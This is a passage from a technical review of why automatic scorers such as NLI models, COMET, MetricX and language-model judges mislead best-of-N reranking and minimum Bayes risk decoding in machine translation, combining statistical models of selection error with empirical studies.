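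$$\text{margin} = \frac{m(s,s)-m(s,s')}{m(s,s)-m(s,u)}$$

A margin of 0 means the scorer rates the edited sentence as identical to the original, and a margin of 1 means it rates the two as unrelated. The table gives average scores, with each scorer's scores put on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Scorer | Identical | Edited | Unrelated | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI, weaker of the two directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
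| NLI, edited sentence entails original | 0.784 | 0.432 | 0.042 | 0.473 |
| NLI, original entails edited sentence | 0.784 | 0.469 | 0.043 | 0.424 |
| Language model as judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
| Word overlap | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LaBSE, a sentence-embedding model | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| BERTScore with CamemBERTv2 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |

All seven embedding and BERTScore set-ups had margins between 0.022 and 0.039, lower than plain word overlap. They ranked the identical sentence above the edited one every time, but this shows little because the edit was the only difference between the two. Real candidates also differ in wording, which can easily move the score by more than 2% to 4% of its range. The 94.5% and 89.3% in the Greek test are limited in the same way, because they also count a tiny lead as a success.

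#### Why NLI did better

An NLI model learns what follows from a sentence, and replacing "must" with "may" changes what follows. Many of these edits break the entailment in only one direction. For example, "the driver must stop" normally entails "the driver may stop", but not the reverse. This fits the table, where each direction alone has a margin below 0.5.

Baral also suggests that the model may recognise the form of these edits without being sensitive to their legal effect, because NLI training data contain many contrasts between "all" and "some" or between a statement and its negation.

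LexFlip also has no harmless paraphrases for comparison, so it shows that bidirectional NLI reacts to these changes of meaning, but not whether it reacts to harmless rewordings too. The NLI model gave sentences paired with themselves an average entailment probability of only 0.78, and exceeded 0.99 for just 1.3% of them. A model that scores exact copies this low may also give low scores to harmless rewordings, and the earlier results on rephrased sentences make this a real concern.

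#### The judge and the choice of scorer

The language-model judge, deepseek-chat, gave the edited clauses an average of 6.69 out of 10. Much of this leniency came from its instructions to deduct one point per legal error, under which a clause that reversed the original meaning could lose only one point. When Baral removed the list of error types and gave a bare instruction, the margin rose to 0.687, about the same as for NLI. The judge was also inconsistent about direction, giving 4.72 points when "must" became "may" but 8.02 when "may" became "must".

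Nearly every scorer missed certain edits. Averaged over 13 scorers, the margin was 0.333 for removing a negation but only 0.035 for swapping the insurer and the insured. The second figure comes from 14 sentences, and Baral relied on the words' definitions instead of asking lawyers to rate the edits. Still, most readers would consider the swap a real change of meaning, because it changes which party has to pay.

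Scorers are usually chosen by how well they agree with human ratings, which would not have revealed these failures. Baral also tested the scorers on simplified insurance clauses that five law students had rated for legal meaning. The difference in length between the two texts had a correlation of 0.64 with the ratings, because shorter clauses had often lost something. The best embedding or BERTScore set-up reached 0.48, and bidirectional NLI reached 0.40. On LexFlip, the same length measure had a margin of 0.011, the lowest of all, because "must" and "may" are each one word long.

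## How does a scoring error turn into a wrong choice?

A scoring error matters in reranking only if it changes which candidate comes first. Whether it does depends on the direction of the error and on the other candidates.

Suppose a pool contains four equally good translations, and a scorer has a 20% chance of wrongly lowering each one's score, perhaps because of a harmless synonym. If the errors are independent, all four lose points in only 0.16% of pools. In the rest, at least one good translation keeps its score and can still win. But if all four share the feature that triggers the penalty, such as British spelling, the scorer penalises either all of them or none, and the chance that all four lose points rises to 20%.

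A false bonus is more dangerous than a false penalty, because one overrated candidate is enough to decide the choice. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are bad but contain something that the scorer greatly overrates. A pool of 10 candidates includes at least one such output 9.6% of the time, and a pool of 100 includes one 63% of the time. Sampling more candidates therefore helps against isolated false penalties but makes a false bonus more likely to lead to a wrong choice.

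*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates a small example exactly. A model has five possible outputs with an average true reward of 0.31, and the scorer overrates two bad ones that the model rarely produces. As the number of samples, N, grows, the average true reward of the best-of-N output first rises to about 0.68. It then falls towards 0.10, because one of the overrated outputs appears in almost every pool and is selected. In a second version, the scorer's largest error is on an output that the model already produces often, and selection lowers the average true reward from the start.

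### Quality plus error

A simple model shows how much of a winner's score is real. Write the score of a candidate as its true quality plus an error:

$$s = q + e$$

Let $q$ and $e$ be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$. Let $m_N$ be the expected maximum of $N$ independent standard normal values, which is 1.54 for $N = 10$ and 2.51 for $N = 100$. The winner's expected score is $\sqrt{2}\,m_N$.

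To find out how much of that score is quality, we need the average quality of candidates with a given score. For normal variables it is

$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\, s$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of quality and error. With equal variances, the fraction is one half, so on average the winner owes half its score to quality and half to a lucky error:

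$$E[q_{\text{win}}] = E[e_{\text{win}}] = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,m_N}{2} = \frac{m_N}{\sqrt{2}}$$

| Candidates | Best quality in the pool | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

The scorer's errors in this example average zero across all candidates, but a candidate with an error that raises its score is more likely to be chosen, so the chosen candidate's score tends to be too high. This selection effect is one source of metric bias. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises the chosen candidate's score by 1.37, but only half of that increase comes from better text.

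The winner's quality still rises as the number of candidates, N, increases. A larger error variance slows the rise but does not reverse it. With three times the error variance, the winner's quality would be 0.77 for 10 candidates and 1.25 for 100.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same model, with normally distributed quality and error, to relate ranking accuracy, the usual measure for reward models, to the quality lost in selection. When the two variances are equal, the scorer ranks a random pair correctly 75% of the time and captures 71% of the gain that a perfect scorer would achieve.

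Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, called this loss to noise a regressional Goodhart effect, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They noted that if normal, independent noise were the only problem, true reward would have to keep rising with the score. In their experiments, which used a large reward model in place of human judgement, true reward rose and then fell, so at least one of the noise model's assumptions must fail in practice.

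### When more candidates make the output worse

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, describe exactly what has to go wrong. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of outputs at score percentile $u$, where 0 is the lowest score the model's outputs get for that prompt and 1 is the highest. The expected quality of the best-of-N output is

$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

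The weight $N u^{N-1}$ shifts towards the highest-scoring outputs as N grows. With 64 candidates, nearly half of all winners come from the top 1% of outputs by score. Gui and colleagues prove that $V(N)$ can fall only if $Q$ decreases somewhere, meaning that higher scores there go with worse text. Independent, normally distributed errors never cause such a decrease.

#### Heavy-tailed errors

One way to get a downturn is for huge errors to be fairly common. Suppose half of all candidates are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. To reach a score of $s$, a good candidate needs an error of $s-1$ and a bad one needs an error of $s$. With $p_e$ as the probability density of the error, the odds that a candidate with that score is good are

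$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid s)}{P(\text{bad} \mid s)} = \frac{p_e(s-1)}{p_e(s)}$$

The table compares three error distributions. For normal errors with variance 1, the odds are $e^{s-0.5}$, which grows without limit as $s$ increases. For Laplace errors with scale 1, whose tails shrink exponentially, the odds stay at 2.7. The last column uses a heavy-tailed distribution, whose density shrinks like $1/t^4$ for a large error $t$.

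| Score | Good, normal errors | Good, Laplace errors | Good, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 73% | 52% |

With heavy tails, an error of 50 is almost as likely as an error of 49, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. The chance that the candidate is good returns to 50%, the same as for a random pick. Gui and colleagues prove this pattern for any bounded measure of quality, if the errors are independent of quality. Best-of-N keeps improving with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and falls back to the average with heavy-tailed errors.

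Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that selecting for an ever higher score gives no gain in the limit if the errors are independent and heavy-tailed enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found only a weak effect for normal errors, but found that the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal when errors follow a power law.

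Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in practice. They used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, though not as proof. They note that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

#### Errors that depend on quality

If a scorer's errors vary most on bad text, choosing the candidate with the highest score can be worse than choosing at random, even when the errors are normally distributed. Suppose again that half the candidates have quality 1 and half have quality 0. The scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the good candidates and 2 on the bad ones. A good candidate then beats a bad one 69% of the time, so the scorer looks useful in a test on pairs. But in a large pool, nearly all the highest scores belong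 to bad candidates, because good candidates rarely have errors large enough to reach those scores.

| Candidates | Chance that the winner is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 100 | about 0.1% |

Gui and colleagues found the same thing in simulations with up to 512 candidates. In one case where best-of-N quality declined, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. Examining the score distribution, as Kwa and colleagues did, would not reveal the problem either, because the scores have light tails. Gui and colleagues also tried to use the spread of the top scores to predict where limiting N would help, but the AUROC was 0.355, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance.

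A scorer may make large errors on unusual text because it has seen few examples of it. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) offer this explanation for an experiment where best-of-N accuracy on school mathematics problems peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates.

#### Why small pools can hide the problem

The point where $Q$ starts to fall determines how large a pool must be before the damage shows. If the scorer goes wrong only on the top 0.1% of outputs, a pool of 10 includes at least one of those outputs about 1% of the time, a pool of 32 about 3%, and a pool of 512 about 40%. A developer who tests with 10 candidates and deploys with 512 could miss the problem.

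Gui and colleagues found declines in only a few real candidate pools, all in code generation. But those pools had 32 responses per prompt, so errors in the top 0.1% would have had little effect on the results, which limits what we can conclude from them.

### How paraphrases lose an MBR vote

A false penalty can make MBR choose a wrong answer even when most of the samples are right. Suppose a model produces five translations of the sentence about Green. Three are paraphrases with the correct year, and two have the wrong year and differ from each other only by a comma. The scorer gives the two wrong translations a similarity of 1.0, any pair of one right and one wrong translation 0.3, and any two right translations $p$.

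Leaving out each candidate's comparison with itself, the averages are

$$\text{right: } \frac{2p + 2(0.3)}{4} \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{1.0 + 3(0.3)}{4} = 0.475$$

| Similarity between right paraphrases | Average, right | Average, wrong | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.475 | Right |
| 0.65 | 0.475 | 0.475 | Tie |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.475 | Wrong |

The tipping point is $p = 0.65$, where $2p + 0.6 = 1.9$. Below it, the wrong year wins with two votes against three. A majority can lose an election in the same way when similar candidates split its vote. Including self-comparisons would not move the tipping point if the scorer gives all exact copies the same score, because every candidate's total would rise by the same amount.

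A bigger pool with the same proportions doesn't help. With $k$ right and $m$ wrong candidates, similarity $w$ between wrong ones and $c$ between right and wrong ones, the right answer wins if

$$p > \frac{(m-1)\,w + (k-m)\,c}{k-1}$$

With 60 right and 40 wrong candidates and the same similarities as before, the tipping point is 0.76, so the paraphrases would need a higher similarity to win than in the pool of five. With a larger majority of 80 right and 20 wrong, the tipping point drops to 0.47.

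#### Insensitivity lowers the tolerance for paraphrases

Now suppose the scorer in the example is insensitive to years and gives a right and a wrong translation a similarity of 0.95. The tipping point for the five candidates rises from 0.65 to 0.975, so the right answer loses even if its paraphrases score 0.97 with each other. Hardly any scorer consistently rates paraphrases that highly. Overpenalisation and insensitivity therefore make each other's effects worse, and a small amount of one is enough to cause a wrong choice when there is a lot of the other.

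This may be why COMET chose "1980" although most of the samples had the right year, but a single candidate with a high score of its own could also have caused that.

Removing duplicates also changes the vote. In their tests with BLEU and chrF, Amrhein and Sennrich kept only one copy of each sample so that no candidate could gain by matching itself exactly. If the two wrong translations in the example were identical, only one would remain, with an average of 0.3, and the right answer would win even with $p$ at 0.6. But if they differed by a single comma, both would be kept. Removing duplicates can also hurt, since the model may produce a translation many times because it is right.

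#### The vague answer

An average can also favour a candidate that isn't the best match for any group. Suppose the model adds a sixth translation, "Green later left the band", and the scorer gives it a similarity of 0.7 to each of the other five. Even if the three right paraphrases get a perfect 1.0 with each other, they average 0.66, so the vague sentence wins with 0.70. This can happen even if the scorer is entirely accurate, because the vague sentence leaves out the year and so partly matches every other translation.

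*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) tested a related weakness on 3,000 pools containing 350,000 outputs, grouped within each pool by shared structure. With commonly used utility metrics, MBR picked the output most consistent with its own group less than half the time. The test measures consistency, so an output that fails it may not be a bad text.

### Voting over clusters

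Some systems group equivalent answers into clusters and choose from the largest. For short answers, such as the result of a calculation, a system can compare the answers directly and output the most common one, which is called self-consistency. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024) note in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws* that self-consistency is a special case of MBR, where the similarity is 1 if two answers are the same and 0 if they differ.

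When the candidates are whole sentences, the system needs a scorer, such as NLI run in both directions, to decide which ones are equivalent, and a scoring error can split the vote in the same way. In the five-candidate example, a perfect scorer gives the right answer three votes against two. If the scorer rejects one paraphrase of the right answer, the vote is tied at two each. If it treats none of the paraphrases as equivalent, the right answer is split into three clusters of one, and the wrong answer wins with two votes.

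How often this happens depends on how the system builds its clusters. Suppose the test accepts each pair of true paraphrases with 90% probability, independently of the others.

- If every pair in a cluster has to pass, the three right answers stay together 73% of the time.
- If the system compares each new answer only with the first member of a cluster, they stay together 81% of the time.
- If one accepted pair is enough to join an answer to a cluster, they stay together 97% of the time.

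The last rule handles overpenalisation best, but rules that tolerate this error are more exposed to the opposite one, insensitivity. There are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the test wrongly accepts each pair with a probability of 5%, there is a 26% chance that at least one pair joins the two clusters. The resulting cluster of five contains both years, and the vote can no longer separate them.

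Clustering also makes small errors matter more. Near the threshold, a drop of 0.04 in an NLI probability can remove a whole vote, while the same drop in one MBR comparison would lower a candidate's average over four comparisons by only 0.01.

### Which errors does averaging cancel?

MBR gives each candidate many scores, one for each pseudo-reference, and averaging them removes some errors. To see which, split the utility metric's score for candidate $h$ and pseudo-reference $s$ into four parts:

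$$u(h,s) = t(h,s) + a_h + b_s + \varepsilon_{hs}$$

Here $t(h,s)$ is the true similarity. The error $a_h$ belongs to the candidate and is the same against every pseudo-reference, $b_s$ belongs to the pseudo-reference, and $\varepsilon_{hs}$ belongs to that one pair. Averaging over $n$ pseudo-references gives

$$\bar{u}(h) = \bar{t}(h) + a_h + \bar{b} + \bar{\varepsilon}_h$$

The term $\bar{b}$ is the same for all candidates, so it can't change their order. If the pair errors are independent, averaging over $n$ pseudo-references reduces their standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so a standard deviation of 0.2 for a single pair becomes 0.02 for $\bar{\varepsilon}_h$ with 100 pseudo-references. Adding pseudo-references doesn't reduce $a_h$.

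A candidate error can come from the scorer's design. COMET's network takes the candidate's vector as a separate input, so some wordings may get a higher score against any reference. MBR then selects for this error, $a_h$, just as best-of-N selects for $e$ in the quality-plus-error model. QE reranking has only one score per candidate, so it can't reduce any of the error by averaging.

Errors in scoring individual pairs can also accumulate against one candidate. Suppose a scorer penalises any mismatch between "draft" and "draught", and 90 of 100 pseudo-references contain "draft" while the other 10 contain "draught". A candidate with "draught" loses points against 90 of them, while one with "draft" loses points against only 10. Averaging doesn't cancel the penalty, because it recurs across most of the pseudo-references. MBR therefore tends to favour the wording that the model produces most often.

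In general, let $v$ be the variance of a candidate's error against one pseudo-reference and $c$ the covariance between its errors against two of them. The variance of the averaged error is

$$\frac{v}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) c$$

Only the first term vanishes as $n$ grows. Suppose a single error has a standard deviation of 0.2, and a quarter of its variance is common to all pseudo-references. Going from 10 to 100 pseudo-references then reduces the standard deviation of the averaged error by only about 11%, from 0.114 to 0.101, and no number of pseudo-references can bring it below 0.1.

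Kamigaito and colleagues express the same idea in terms of the spread of the scores. They show that the squared error of an MBR average equals the average squared error of the individual scores minus their variance around the average. Suppose people would rate a candidate 0.8. If two pseudo-references give it 0.6 and 1.0, each score is off by 0.2, but the average is exactly right. If both give it 0.6, each score is again off by 0.2, and so is the average. Varied pseudo-references therefore help, but variety doesn't help if the scorer makes the same mistake with all of them.

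*Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, MBR approaches the output with the highest expected utility at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of samples $n$ grows. The metric defines that utility, so if it overrates a candidate against every reference, more samples only make MBR more likely to choose that candidate.

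### Narrow margins

Even a small error can change the winner if the two leading candidates have nearly equal scores. In the quality-plus-error model, let $g$ be the difference in true quality between two candidates. The difference between their errors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the scorer puts the worse one first with probability

$$P(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

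where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For a difference of 2 the probability is 8%, for a difference of 1 it is 24%, and for a difference of 0.1 it is 47%, almost a coin toss. Larger pools make close calls more common. The expected quality gap between the best and second-best candidates is 0.54 in a pool of 10 but 0.36 in a pool of 100.

In *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) measured how much harmless changes shift the scores of image captions. They tested five evaluators that score a caption against its image, including a GPT-5-based judge and CLIPScore, which compares CLIP's vectors for the image and caption. The changes included flipping the image, moving its main object to another corner, and adding an adjective to the caption. For 96.6% of a sample of 480 pairs, most raters considered the two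 versions equally good. Flipping the image or moving the object typically shifted scores by 6% to 9%.

The researchers then estimated how often such shifts would reverse a ranking. They assumed two captioning systems whose scores differ by 0.7 points on a 100-point scale, drew a random shift for each, and counted how often the shifts put the lower-scoring system ahead:

| Change | CLIPScore | PAC-S | UMIC | FLEUR | GPT-5 judge |
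|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main object moved | 36% | 37% | 27% | 25% | 23% |
| Image flipped vertically | 28% | 29% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Cultural adjective, such as "African" | 16% | 15% | 12% | 11% | 10% |
| Economic adjective, such as "expensive" | 12% | 11% | 9% | 8% | 7% |

These figures come from a simulated stress test, not from real pairs of systems. The calculation treats the two shifts as independent, but when a reranker compares captions for the same image, a change to the image affects all of them and may not change their order. The figures for wording, 7% to 16%, are therefore more relevant to reranking than the 37%. Even the wording figures involve a debatable edit, because "an expensive car" says more than "a car". But a general penalty for unsupported adjectives can't explain the shifts, because CLIPScore fell by 7% for "African" and rose by about 1% for "American" on the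 same kinds of image. The exact percentages also need caution, because Agarwal and colleagues report risks above 50% for smaller gaps, which is impossible when two independent draws are equally likely to fall in either order.

Choosing the worse of two almost equally good candidates loses little quality. In the quality-plus-error model, the expected loss from comparing two candidates is their difference in quality times the chance that the scorer ranks them in the wrong order. This loss is 0.05 for a difference of 0.1, 0.24 for a difference of 1, and 0.16 for a difference of 2, so it is largest when the difference is moderate.

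This holds only if candidates with close scores are also close in quality. An insensitive scorer can give close scores to candidates that differ widely in quality. In Baral's legal test, for example, edits such as "must" to "may" barely changed the embedding models' scores, so a switch between two candidates with almost equal scores could still change a legal duty.

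## What has happened when these scorers chose the output?

Machine translation researchers have used COMET, MetricX and similar scorers to choose from real pools of candidates, then examined the selected translations. They mostly found insensitivity and metric bias. There is much less evidence that overpenalisation makes a system reject a good paraphrase.

### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich, who found the "1980" example, also measured how often such errors occur. They ran MBR on about 2,000 news sentences from 2021, half from German to English and half from English to German, with 100 samples per sentence. A program compared the numbers in each chosen translation with those in the source. It flagged some correct translations, such as "15:00" for "3 pm", so they checked the flagged errors by hand.

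The tests used two COMET models, both now outdated. One was trained on overall ratings in 2020 and the other on MQM ratings in 2021. The table shows genuine number errors as a share of all numbers, with both translation directions combined. For people's names, it shows an automatic score out of 100 for how well they match the names in a human translation.

| Utility metric | Wrong numbers | Names, German to English | Names, English to German |
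|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words | 4.6% | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| COMET, overall ratings | 7.2% | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| COMET, MQM ratings | 16.6% | 58.2 | 53.3 |

With the MQM-based COMET, the system chose nearly four times as many wrong numbers as with BLEU. The results for names are less uniform, since the other COMET model did about as well as BLEU when translating into English and clearly worse only into German. The name score is also a rough measure, since a second human translation scored only 73.7 into English and 77.7 into German.

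Beam search, which looks for a highly probable translation without a scorer, beat all four metrics on names and on the automatic number check. Part of the problem is therefore the candidate pool, because random samples from a model contain more errors than its most probable translations, and a scorer that misses wrong numbers has more chances to pick one. The translation models were also small by the standards of the time.

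Pseudo-references could be another cause. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich replaced them with two human translations and chose the sample closest to those. With the MQM-based COMET, the automatic number score rose from 82.4 to 91.4 for translation into English and from 77.1 to 86.0 for translation into German. The other COMET model's scores hardly changed. Bad pseudo-references explain much of the MQM-based model's trouble with numbers, but almost none of the other model's.

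### What one edit does to a candidate's score

A wrong number in the winning translation doesn't prove that the scorer overlooked it, because the translation may have won on other merits. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore measured the effect of the number alone. They took a human translation $h$ as the candidate, made one edit to get $h'$, and compared both with the same 100 pseudo-references $S$:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\big[u(h',s) - u(h,s)\big]$$

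Since nothing else changes, $\Delta$ is the effect of the edit on the candidate's MBR score. The edits changed numbers and names, and random nouns for comparison. The table shows how far the score fell with the COMET model based on overall ratings.

| Edit | Number | Name | Noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character replaced, German to English | 0.024 | 0.056 | 0.270 |
| One character replaced, English to German | 0.011 | 0.064 | 0.180 |
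| Whole number or word replaced, German to English | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.320 |
| Whole number or word replaced, English to German | 0.040 | 0.103 | 0.347 |
| Average, including added and deleted characters | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.232 |

A wrong letter in a noun lowered the learned score 11 to 16 times as much as a wrong digit did. Most readers would understand the misspelled noun, but they couldn't work out the right year from a wrong one. BLEU fell more for wrong numbers than for misspelled nouns, and chrF++ fell about equally for both.

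The small drops help explain why COMET passed an earlier test. In the 2021 metrics competition, it usually scored a correct human translation higher than a copy with swapped numbers. A lead of 0.02 is enough to pass such a test, but not to decide between candidates that also differ in wording.

Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the analysis with two human translations as references and edited beam search outputs as candidates. The average drop in COMET score nearly doubled for number errors, to 0.068, and grew to 0.360 for noun errors. Good references made COMET more sensitive to both kinds of error, but number errors still lowered the score much less than noun errors.

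### Did people prefer the chosen translations?

A system could choose more wrong numbers and still produce better translations overall, so Kovacs and colleagues used human raters to test whether the translations were better. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a language model from 2023, produced 128 translations of each source segment in 14 language pairs. The researchers then ran MBR or QE reranking with one metric at a time. For comparison, they used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at every step and involves no scorer.

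The table gives average automatic scores. All the metrics use human references except CometKiwi-23, a quality estimation (QE) model. Lower scores are better for MetricX, and higher scores are better for the others.

| Translation chosen by | MetricX-23 | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-23-XXL | COMET-22 | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 85.2 | 57.2 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.66 | 85.5 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 50.3 |
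| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | 89.9 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi-23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | 85.5 | 85.2 | 51.7 |
| COMET-22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | 79.3 | 87.4 | 55.3 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | 85.7 | 58.6 |

Each metric gives its best score to the translations selected with it. This is inevitable for CometKiwi, which scores a translation the same way during selection and evaluation. The other metrics compared candidates with pseudo-references during selection and with human references during evaluation, but they still scored their own selections best.

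Choosing translations with MetricX more than halved their MetricX error score and improved their XCOMET and CometKiwi scores, but lowered their chrF by 7 points. These results don't establish whether the translations got better, because a good paraphrase can lower chrF, and the learned metrics were trained on similar data and may share the same faults.

Human raters then marked errors under the MQM scheme in 400 segments for each of six language pairs. Choosing translations with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In four cases the chosen translations were significantly worse than the greedy ones, including the Chinese-to-English translations chosen with MetricX, although other learned metrics had scored them as significantly better. The raters found a clear improvement only when several metrics were used together to choose the translations.

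#### More fluent but less accurate

Selecting outputs with a single metric tended to improve fluency in languages with plenty of training data, but it made accuracy worse in most language pairs. For Chinese user reviews translated into English, selecting with MetricX reduced the penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 points per segment but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. The net effect varied by type of text. On German translations of social media posts, raters gave MetricX's choices a slightly lower total penalty than the greedy decoding outputs (1.17 against 1.29).

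In one Chinese text, a customer asks whether an item has shipped, and the next sentence reads roughly "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon". Both MetricX and XCOMET chose a translation in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". The rater gave it 10 points for inaccuracy, but XCOMET scored it 1.000, the highest of all the translations compared. Missing context may have contributed to the mistake, because the system chose each segment's translation separately, while the raters saw the surrounding document. On its own, "not yet" could refer to stock or shipping.

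### Why did earlier studies favour MBR?

The result contradicts earlier human evaluations. According to Kovacs et al., studies by Freitag et al. (2022, 2023) and Tomani et al. (2023) all found that people preferred translations chosen by MBR or QE reranking.

Kovacs and colleagues' main explanation is that translation models have improved. In their study, raters scored greedy decoding higher than the human references in all six language pairs, whereas in the earlier work the references had scored higher. If selection used to help mainly by making translations more fluent, a model whose output is already fluent has little to gain from it, and the scorer's remaining mistakes about accuracy can outweigh that gain. This fits the ratings, but they didn't test it by running the same selection on an older, weaker model.

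They also point out that MetricX, as used for MBR, doesn't take the source as input. An output with a fluent mistake can therefore win if many of the other samples contain the same mistake. This can't be the whole explanation, since the QE models do take the source as input and their choices didn't generally beat greedy decoding either.

The kind of text doesn't explain the difference. The raters' scores showed no clear pattern across categories, even though the test included speech transcripts and social media posts, which are rare in the metrics' training data.

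Another possibility is that the raters judged translations chosen with the wrong metrics. The 2022 study, as Amrhein and Sennrich describe it, compared BLEURT's choices with beam search output, but Kovacs and colleagues had no ratings of translations chosen with BLEURT. They tried to fill this gap by checking how well each metric's scores agreed with the ratings they had. For English to German, the rank correlations of single metrics ranged from about 0.04 to 0.13, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. BLEURT's correlation was among the highest, but only slightly above the others.

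Those correlations come from a biased sample, because most of the translations had already been ranked first by some metric. A metric might separate good translations from bad ones much better in the full pool of 128. The ratings are also noisy, because each source segment had only one rater. The old and new studies differ in translation model, metrics and reference quality, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the results.

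### When a related metric does the checking

Developers often try to avoid metric bias by choosing outputs with one metric and evaluating them with another. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) tested this precaution in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They use the term "metric interference" for any case in which a translation is evaluated with the same metric that influenced it, or a related one.

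In one experiment, researchers had Tower-v2-7B, a language model for translation, produce 20 candidates per sentence. For English to Chinese translation, MBR with COMET-22 raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 but lowered chrF from 43.2 to 39.8. By a rule of thumb they cite, a COMET gain of more than one point normally means people will prefer the new system more than 90% of the time. They don't think the rule holds when COMET was used to choose the translations.

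To see what a more ordinary improvement looks like, the researchers compared Tower's 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models, both with greedy decoding. COMET and chrF agreed on whether the translation had improved or got worse for more than 70% of sentences. With COMET-based MBR, the two metrics agreed for about 63%, and for about a third of sentences COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average.

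Choosing translations with BLEURT also inflated their COMET scores relative to chrF, though less strongly, so COMET is not an independent check on BLEURT's choices. chrF may instead be too harsh, penalising a chosen translation just for its wording.

The same pattern appeared with human ratings. In the 2024 WMT competition, automatic metrics ranked a Tower system that used COMET for MBR first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not rank it first in all 11. Pombal and colleagues compared its English-to-Chinese translations with GPT-4's, which were not chosen using COMET. For the same change in human rating, the Tower system tended to gain more COMET points. The two systems differ in more than their decoding, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between two versions of Tower.

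#### Language models as judges

Using a language model as the scorer didn't remove the bias. Pombal and colleagues tried two such judges, Prometheus 2 7B and InstructScore, on Chinese-to-English translations. Higher is better in every column.

| Translation chosen by | chrF | COMET-22 | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| COMET-22 | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
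| Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
| InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

Each judge strongly preferred its own choices to greedy decoding and slightly preferred the other judge's choices to greedy decoding. COMET and chrF scores both fell. The judges are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect may differ for a judge such as Gemini 3.5 Flash, but any scorer that makes errors is subject to the selection effect.

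#### Does switching metrics help?

For the 2024 competition, Pombal and colleagues measured how well several metrics agreed with human judgments when ranking the Tower system against its competitors. They used soft pairwise accuracy, which also accounts for how certain each ranking is and equals 1 for perfect agreement. COMET, which had chosen Tower's translations, scored 0.828. MetricX and CometKiwi scored 0.822 and XCOMET scored 0.820, so switching to another metric brought no improvement in this case.

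A proposed correction, MintAdjust, uses translations that no metric has chosen to learn to predict COMET scores from the scores of several other metrics. For the Tower system, it replaces the real COMET score with the predicted one. This left accuracy almost unchanged at 0.828 in the main test and raised it from 0.678 to 0.685 against only the strongest competitors. Other combinations of metrics and training systems reached up to 0.866, but that figure is probably optimistic because it is the best result from many variants tried on the same competition data.

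### Other versions of MBR and larger pools

Metric bias also occurs in variants of standard MBR. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested the standard form and two variants. Probabilistic MBR saves computation by scoring only some of the pairs and estimating the rest, while model-based MBR weights the pseudo-references by the translation model's own probabilities.

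They translated English into German with M2M100, a small model from 2020, and used 256 candidates and 256 pseudo-references. The table shows changes from a baseline without MBR.

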